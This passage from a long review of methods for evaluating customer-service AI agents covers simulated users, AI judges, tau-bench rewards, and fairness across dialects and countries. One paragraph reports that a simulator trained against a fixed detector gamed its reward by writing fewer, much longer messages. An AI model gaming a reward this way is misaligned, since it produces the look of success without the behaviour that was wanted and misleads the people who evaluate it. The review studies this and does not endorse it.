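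The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0. Comparing the three groups of people with each other gave an index of 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The figure for people looks somewhat too high. It includes a score of 97.4 for the survey, meaning that answers differed by an average of 2.6% of the scale. Neighbouring answers to a five-point question are 25% of the scale apart, so people would have to give identical answers about nine times out of ten after different conversations. The calculation for people may have compared group averages, which are much more stable than single answers. If people had scored only 78.3 on the survey, like the best simulator, their index would be 89.5, which is still far above 76.0, so the main conclusion holds.

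Because the index is an average, it can obscure the component that matters most to a particular developer. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the gap in success rates was 8.1 points, the same as the gap between groups of people, but the model's index was only 60.3 because it didn't write like a customer. A developer who mainly wants a realistic success rate might still find it more useful than DeepSeek-V3.1, whose gap was 11.9 points. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the components separately.

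### Trying to make simulators more human

An obvious remedy is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors. They tried this on 50 tasks:

| | People | Standard instruction | New instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
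| Uncertain messages | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages with dashes | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Gap in success rates | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model became less polite, but it also became much too hesitant and, despite the instruction, showed less emotion. This was one instruction for one model, so a better instruction might work. Still, adjusting a simulator until one behaviour looks right can easily make others worse.

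In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator instead. They rewarded a small language model for conveying everything in its instruction and for writing messages that a second program, trained to distinguish real users' messages from simulated ones, classified as real. When they left the second program unchanged, the simulator soon learned to pass as real by writing fewer, much longer messages, so they retrained the program every 25 steps.

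The resulting simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. A valid conversation had to convey at least 80% of the user's requirements, end properly and seem natural. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model, conveyed its instructions well but seemed natural only 10.2% of the time. The standard for naturalness was fairly lenient, because a conversation passed if at least one of three detectors classified it as human. UserLM-2.0 was trained on conversations from WildChat, where people talk to a general-purpose chatbot, so it may not resemble someone arguing with an airline. Even if a simulator sounds like a real user, agents may succeed at a different rate with it than with real users.

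### When a language model fills in the questionnaire

After each conversation, the participants answered eight multiple-choice questions about task success, efficiency, the number of clarifying questions, the effort of answering them, human-likeness, flow, overall performance, and whether they would use the agent again. Zhou and colleagues had language models answer the same questions and looked most closely at GPT-5.1.

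GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, which is more than half the length of a scale whose only answers were "no", "partially" and "yes". Its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were also 0.83 points higher, on a five-point scale, but its ratings for task success were 0.15 points lower. A company that relied on these ratings would believe that its agent sounds human when many customers find it robotic.

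GPT-5.1 has no purchases of its own to return, so it can only guess how a customer would answer the question about reuse. The gap in human-likeness ratings may come partly from the participants' screen, which also showed the agent's intermediate steps, such as searches. Some participants said these steps made the agent's replies seem long-winded. A different interface might have brought people's ratings closer to the model's.

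### Who is wrong, the user or the rule?

People's verdicts on task success were almost unrelated to τ-bench's reward. Of the 180 conversations with a reward of 0, people judged 127 (70.6%) successful. Of the 315 with a reward of 1, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful, so at most 67% successful. Their verdicts therefore matched the reward in about 53% of conversations, while chance would produce 55%, so kappa is about −0.04.

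One answer to the question about success explains some of this. Participants could say that the agent hadn't completed the task because of a policy, which it had clearly explained. In 81% of these cases the reward was 1. The user's answer and the reward can both be correct, for example when a customer didn't get a refund and wasn't entitled to one. But even if all of the 33% were justified refusals, counting them as successes would raise kappa only to about 0.2.

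When a user reports success but the reward is 0, the user may have missed an error. Mei can't see the database, so if the agent promises a refund but sends it to the wrong account, she won't know until the money fails to arrive. The rule can also be too strict. It accepts only one final state of the database, so an agent gets 0 for a different solution that suits the customer just as well. An agent also gets 0 for leaving out the second amount, even if the person playing Mei has forgotten about it and is satisfied.

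*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) provides some evidence that missing information is a large part of the problem. Three people read 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers on τ²-bench. They were satisfied with 40, of which 23 (57.5%) had failed by the rule. The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so their satisfaction did not help identify failures.

In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% had failed. A language model that could see the customer's goal and the agent's tool use did much better, since only 20% of the conversations it approved had failed. It was also told to judge whether the agent had solved the problem, so the extra information may not be the only reason it did better. But no judge could have predicted the rewards this well if they were mostly arbitrary.

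When a user reports failure but the reward is 1, the scoring rule may be too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, or about 16% of all 165. In the tasks it passes, the database should stay unchanged, for example because the customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A customer who gets no explanation is still right to report a failure.

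Newer versions only partly fix this. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release of τ²-bench can also use a language model to check statements about the conversation in 112 shop tasks, but only 40 of those tasks include any such statements.

An expert with access to the instruction, the conversation and the database could decide who was right in each case, much as specialists checked AMIE's diagnoses. Without such a review, the 70.6% and the 33% measure disagreement, not error rates for the users or the rule.

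### How PARADISE treated success and satisfaction

PARADISE, a method from 1997, covers both task success and users' satisfaction, whereas τ-bench's reward covers only success. PARADISE predicts satisfaction from task success and from difficulties such as repairs.

PARADISE also gives partial credit. Each scenario has a list of correct details, such as a train from Turin to Milan that leaves in the evening, at 8 p.m. The researchers compare this list with what the agent and the user communicated, and correct for chance. In Walker and colleagues' invented example, one agent got 79.5% of the details right where chance would give 7.9%, so its success score is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.78. Getting one of four details wrong lowers an agent's score slightly, whereas on τ-bench a single wrong detail in the database reduces the reward to 0.

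In a regression like Walker and colleagues', τ-bench's reward would probably get almost no weight, because people's answers to all eight questions were distributed nearly identically whether the reward was 0 or 1. Customers could still care about success. PARADISE's users heard the agent name the wrong city and had to correct it, so errors spoiled their experience, but a database error that a customer hasn't noticed can't affect the rating they give two minutes later.

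Walker and colleagues' warning against applying the weights to other agents seems justified. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that PARADISE predicted satisfaction much better for some systems than for others and couldn't distinguish between groups of users.

### Language models as judges of conversations

Researchers also use language models as third-party judges of finished conversations. Samanta, Shohan and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Agents, Biased Judges*, tested this practice on casual group chats between three AI characters about topics such as cooking or planning an imaginary heist. People and three language models compared 319 pairs of chats.

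| Agreement on the better chat | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Between people | 0.29 |
| Between people and language models | 0.11 to 0.18 |
| Between language models | 0.68 |

The models agreed with each other far more than with people, so adding more AI judges would have made the results look reliable without making them valid.

People called a tie in 21% of cases and the models almost never did, although their instructions allowed it. This explains part of the disagreement, because a judge that never calls a tie can match people in at most 79% of cases. Samanta and colleagues describe the overall match of 46% to 49% as no better than chance. Where people did pick a winner, however, the models chose the same one about 58% to 62% of the time, which is poor but better than the 50% expected from guessing.

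The models' preferences seemed to depend heavily on style. They chose GPT-5.1's chats in 86% to 100% of comparisons, while people chose them in 44%. When the researchers replaced one of three Llama speakers with GPT-5.1, two AI judges preferred the mixed group on all ten topics, but people had no clear preference. The same judges also preferred GPT-5.1's chats with the messages shuffled to coherent chats by the small model Qwen 3 30B on all ten topics. People also liked Qwen's chats least, so comparing the shuffled chats with the same chats in their original order would have been more informative.

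These results don't show that AI judges are unreliable in general. All the speakers were AI characters limited to about 20 words per message, and it is harder to define a good group chat than a correct refund. Bodhwani and colleagues found that two AI judges' satisfaction ratings of customer-service conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 and 0.85, about as well as people's ratings correlated with each other.

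Shoaeinaeini and colleagues found that their two AI judges agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. Agreement between the judges was also a useful sign of when to trust them. They gave the same answer for 74% of the pairs, and people who picked a winner in those pairs agreed with them 83% of the time.

In both of these studies, however, the people were reading someone else's conversation. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether AI judges could predict if users would like research reports tailored to them. The judges did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. A language model can apparently learn to predict what readers tend to think of a transcript without being able to predict what the conversation was like for the user.

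### Combining simulators with people

People who play customers, like AMIE's patient-actors, have less at stake than real ones, so the participants may have checked the amounts less carefully than Mei would. They also all lived in the US, and 89% spoke mainly English. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) covers how simulators' errors can vary with dialect and age. Using real customers would solve the problem of low stakes, but researchers could no longer check the database against a single right answer, because that requires writing down in advance what the customer wants.

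Zhou and colleagues advise comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. Researchers should then report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. Anyone who uses human conversations to improve a simulator should test it on different conversations.

Bodhwani and colleagues' results support this division of labour. Their cheap method, in which an AI judge scores conversations with simulated customers, ranked 25 versions of agents almost exactly as the reward did (correlation 0.94). But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 points apart, the judge ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. Simulators and AI judges can weed out bad agents, but they are less reliable for choosing between two good ones, which companies often have to do.

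Comparing two agents with similar success rates takes many conversations with real people. If one agent succeeds with 64% of customers and another with 74%, a company needs about 330 conversations per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 conversations per agent, the better agent would have to succeed about 87% of the time to give the same chance.

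## Speakers of different dialects and countries: is the measurement fair?

An agent that does well with the US participants in Zhou and colleagues' study may do worse with people who write differently, and a single success rate for all users wouldn't show the difference. A company that wants to treat its customers fairly needs to know whether the agent serves different groups equally well, whether each group understands its questionnaire the same way, and whose answers determine which agent ranks highest. These are separate problems because an agent can serve two groups equally well and still get lower ratings from one of them.

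### One agent and nine groups of customers

For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers of τ-bench's online shop. The researchers ran all 115 shop tasks five times each with a simulated customer, then picked 18, three from each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent never solved to tasks it always solved. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but only the thermostat if the shop has no full-size keyboard with clicky switches and a coloured backlight.

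Each participant did four tasks in random order, two harder and two easier. The agent was always GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the success rates don't apply to today's agents. In the US, the study compared speakers of Standard American English (SAE) with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans. The last column of the table shows how much the results with simulated customers differed from the results with people.

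| Group | Age | People (approx.) | Success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, SAE | all | 120 | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| | 18–34 | 40 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| | 35–54 | 40 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| | 55+ | 40 | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE | all | 100 | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| | 18–34 | 40 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| | 35–54 | 40 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| | 55+ | 22 | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 40 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 40 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
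| Nigeria | 18–34 | 40 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent succeeded 11.2 percentage points less often with AAVE speakers than with SAE speakers. The gap remained when Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI, use of AI and task difficulty, and accounted for each person doing four tasks. SAE speakers' odds of success were then about 1.8 times those of AAVE speakers (p < 0.001).

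The gap was widest among people aged 55 or over, at 19 points (52.1% against 33.4%), and was 8 points in the youngest group. The researchers conclude that it grows significantly with age, but they report only tests within each age group, not a test of whether the gaps differ. The difference between these two gaps is about 11 points, with a margin of error of about 17 points even if every conversation counts as independent, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

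The differences between countries weren't statistically significant, but the agent may still have served some countries better than others. Each country had only about 160 conversations, and detecting a real difference as large as the one between young SAE speakers and Kenyans (49.2% against 43.5%) would take about 1,200 per group.

The researchers also recruited Nigerians differently. Most participants came from Prolific, but few Nigerians were available there, so the researchers used snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. Acquaintances tend to resemble each other, so 40 people recruited this way represent a country less well than 40 strangers do.

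### Dialect, race or reading the instructions

In the US, the researchers kept only white people who said they mostly used SAE and Black people who said they mostly used AAVE, leaving out everyone who mixed the two dialects. This gives a clear contrast, but the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between Black and white Americans that the controls don't cover. Including Black participants who mostly use SAE would have helped.

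The two groups' messages were also similar on the features that Seshadri and colleagues counted. SAE speakers averaged 12.6 words per turn and AAVE speakers 12.4, and both groups were polite in about 19% to 20% of their turns. These counts don't measure how much AAVE appeared in the messages, and someone who speaks a dialect at home may write to a shop in standard English.

The groups differed most in how often the agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the keyboard for the wrong model. This happened in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers and 25.2% with SAE speakers. The agent may have misunderstood the participant, or the participant may have asked for the wrong keyboard. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with human participants and blamed the user alone for 62% and the agent alone for about 25%, but they don't break these figures down by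 dialect. Part of the gap may therefore come from how participants handled complicated written instructions, which real customers don't have to follow.

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by giving an agent the same request in different forms. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested email agents this way with four varieties of English, not including AAVE. Indian English lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on questions about emails. It lowered success by 14.7 points on one of two sets of tool-use tasks and had no significant effect on the other. Singapore English lowered performance on all three tests, by 2.6 to 8.7 points. Indirect phrasing lowered performance by up to 22.4 points, and on two of the three tests it had a larger effect than any of the dialects.

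Wording alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between SAE and AAVE speakers. It is still unclear whether wording alone did so in the four-country study.

### How wrong the simulated customers are for each group

The calibration error in the table is the same kind of weighted gap in success rates that goes into Zhou and colleagues' User-Sim Index:

calibration error = sum over difficulty levels of (share of the human conversations × absolute difference between success with people and success with simulated customers)

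Suppose there are only two difficulty levels, with half the conversations at each. With simulated customers, the agent solves 20% of the hard tasks and 80% of the easy ones. Two groups of people get these results:

| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers | 20% | 80% | 50% | – |
| Group 1 | 35% | 65% | 50% | 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 15 = 15 |
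| Group 2 | 20% | 50% | 35% | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 30 = 15 |

The simulator predicts group 1's average perfectly and overestimates group 2's by 15 points, but both groups have the same calibration error. So we can't tell from this error whether an agent serves a group badly, or even whether the simulator overestimates that group's average.

In the real study, the calibration error was 11.7 for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. The simulated customers' average success on the 18 tasks was 50%, because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks from all six levels. SAE speakers had almost the same average, so the simulator's errors at different levels mostly cancelled out. AAVE speakers averaged about 10.6 points lower, which accounts for roughly half of their calibration error. A developer relying on this simulator would have estimated the overall success rate about right for SAE speakers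 but much too high for AAVE speakers.

The errors are probably overstated for every group, because five runs are too few to establish how hard a task is. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so the hardest level is bound to include some tasks that the agent can sometimes solve. Seshadri and colleagues found that US participants succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks at this level, and concluded that simulators underestimate success on hard tasks. But new runs with the same simulator would probably have produced some successes too. Since they compared every group with the same five runs, this problem affects the size of the errors more than the differences between groups.

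With only five runs per task, it is also hard to judge attempts to improve the simulator. A task with a 50% chance of success would land in a different difficulty level about 75% of the time if the researchers repeated its five runs without changing anything. When they told the simulated customer to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level. They took this as a sign that the instruction matters, but chance could also explain many of the changes.

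Giving the simulator a name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, lowered the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indians, raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans and barely changed it for Nigerians. Much of this variation could be noise, because the difficulty levels are so unstable.

### When the same rating means different things

τ-bench checks every customer's order against the same correct result, so a success means the same thing in Nairobi as in Chicago. A rating of 4 out of 5 may not. Malizia (2022), in *A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale*, reports that older participants rated chatbots as significantly less satisfactory than younger ones did. The chatbots may have served older people worse, or older people may give lower ratings for the same experience.

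Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire works the same way in different groups. In factor analysis, an item's expected rating is:

rating = intercept + loading × experience

The items measure a hidden quality, the user's experience, expressed here in standard deviations above or below the average. The loading is how much the rating rises when the experience improves by one standard deviation. The intercept is the rating that someone with an average experience gives.

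Suppose the travel company's Spanish and Finnish customers both have experiences one standard deviation above average, and the loading is 0.6 in both countries. If the intercept is 3.9 in Spain and 3.5 in Finland, the Spanish customers give 4.5 and the Finnish ones 4.1. The company would wrongly conclude that its chatbot serves Finns worse.

Researchers usually test for invariance in three steps. *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale*, a study of a questionnaire about relationships, explains what each one allows:

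- Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in every group.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare correlations between groups.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too, so researchers can compare average scores.

Questionnaires often have similar loadings across groups but different intercepts. Polat and Renner (2026), in *Psychometric Validation and Preliminary Cross Cultural Comparison*, gave a 14-item questionnaire about chatbots to 184 trainee teachers in Germany and 263 working teachers in Turkey. The loadings were similar, but the intercepts differed significantly, and the researchers had to let four of them vary between the groups before they could treat the rest as equal. Three of those four belonged to the four-item acceptance scale, so a comparison of how well German and Turkish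 teachers accept chatbots would depend on the one item whose intercept was equal in both groups. The samples also differed in age and experience, so nationality may not explain the different intercepts.

Translation alone can cause such differences. *Life satisfaction around the world* compared language versions of a well-known questionnaire within six countries, including Canada and India. Full scalar invariance failed in all six, though only narrowly in three.

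HUMAINE's questions did well on the test of loadings. Prolific found that the loadings differed by less than 0.04 between the US and the UK, between people aged 18–34 and those aged 55 or over, and between ethnic groups. Similar loadings show that the five answers are related to each other in much the same way in each group, but they can't establish Prolific's conclusion that the groups use the questions in the same way. If one overall impression drives most of the answers, as HUMAINE's results suggest, the loadings could be similar even if younger and older people understood "trust" quite differently.

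Different intercepts matter less for HUMAINE than for ordinary ratings, because participants compare two agents. But groups may differ in how large an advantage they need before they pick a winner. Older participants called more ties on task performance than younger ones. Since Petrova and colleagues use the same tie parameter for every group, their model may treat older people's greater reluctance to choose as a weaker preference. It would be useful to test whether the threshold for a tie is the same in each group. HUMAINE also can't show whether the questions work in other countries or languages, because all its participants come from the US and the UK.

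### Whose favourite comes first

Even if every group understood the questions the same way, the ranking would still depend on who took part. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected opinions from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, they held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, all now obsolete. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the first message, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

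The researchers recruited about 300 people each in the UK and the US to match the census, and tried to balance participants from the rest of the world by region. The full sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English.

The ranking of models changed considerably with the sample. Compared with their overall ranks, Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, LLaMA 7B fell seven places in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four in the US. Some of this is chance, because even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. The topic of conversation also affected the ranking. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those without a set theme, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

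Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew small samples from their US participants, found each sample's highest-rated model, and looked at how the wider population had rated it. Samples of 10 or 20 people were more likely than samples of 100 to pick a model that others disliked. Models chosen by 100 men were worse for the population as a whole than models chosen by a representative sample of 100.

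The choices of 100 white participants seemed to give the whole population slightly higher average ratings than the choices of a representative 100, but people who weren't white were worse off. A company that looked only at the average would have preferred the less representative sample.

No model was most people's favourite. In the US, even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if people had chosen at random.

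### Three ways to combine the groups

A pooled win rate can hide a strong preference. Suppose 1,000 of the travel company's customers compare chatbots A and B, and 100 of them belong to a linguistic minority:

| Group | Customers | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 540 (60%) | 360 (40%) |
| Minority | 100 | 20 (20%) | 80 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 560 (56%) | 440 (44%) |

The company sees that A wins 56% of the votes. A would have won 59% if the minority had had no preference. A four-to-one preference for B among a tenth of the customers has changed the result by only three points, and nobody could detect it from the total.

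The most informative solution is a separate ranking for each group. The company would then know to offer B to the minority, if it can. But detecting that 55% of a group prefers one of two agents takes about 780 comparisons, so 22 groups would need more than 17,000 for every pair of agents. Partial pooling reduces this number, but it can hide what is distinctive about a small group. The company would also have to ask customers about their language or ethnicity, and it would still need a default chatbot for people who didn't answer.

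HUMAINE uses population weights to produce a single ranking. If the company had recruited 500 people from each group, with the same preferences, A would have won only 40% of the votes. Weighting the majority's votes by 1.8 and the minority's by 0.2 brings A back to 56%. The weighted result is less precise, because the 1,000 weighted votes contain only about as much information as 610 unweighted ones. Weighting also doesn't protect the minority, who count for exactly 10% and still get the chatbot that most of them don't want.

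The company also has to decide which population to match. Census figures suit a public service, while a travel company may care more about the people who use its chatbot. But if the chatbot works badly for AAVE speakers, few of them may use it, and weights based on current users would make their complaints count for less.

A third option is to choose the agent that does best for its worst-off group. A's lowest win rate is 20% and B's is 40%, so B wins, although 56% of customers prefer A. Kirk and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method that uses this principle to train language models. The rule protects minorities, but it can make everyone else much worse off for a small gain to one group. Win rates also don't measure how badly off anyone is, since the minority may find A good and B slightly better. Applying the rule to task success avoids this problem. Ratings can be used fairly only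 if the intercepts are equal, because otherwise the "worst-off" group may just be the one that gives lower ratings to the same experience.

The rule is also very sensitive to chance. Even if none of 22 groups of 100 people preferred one agent to the other, the lowest of either agent's 22 win rates would typically be about 40%.

Using fewer, larger groups reduces this noise but can hide a disadvantaged group. In Seshadri and colleagues' US sample, the agent's success rate was about 45% both for people under 35 and for people aged 55 or over when SAE and AAVE speakers were combined. Among AAVE speakers aged 55 or over, it was 33.4%, though that figure comes from just 22 people.
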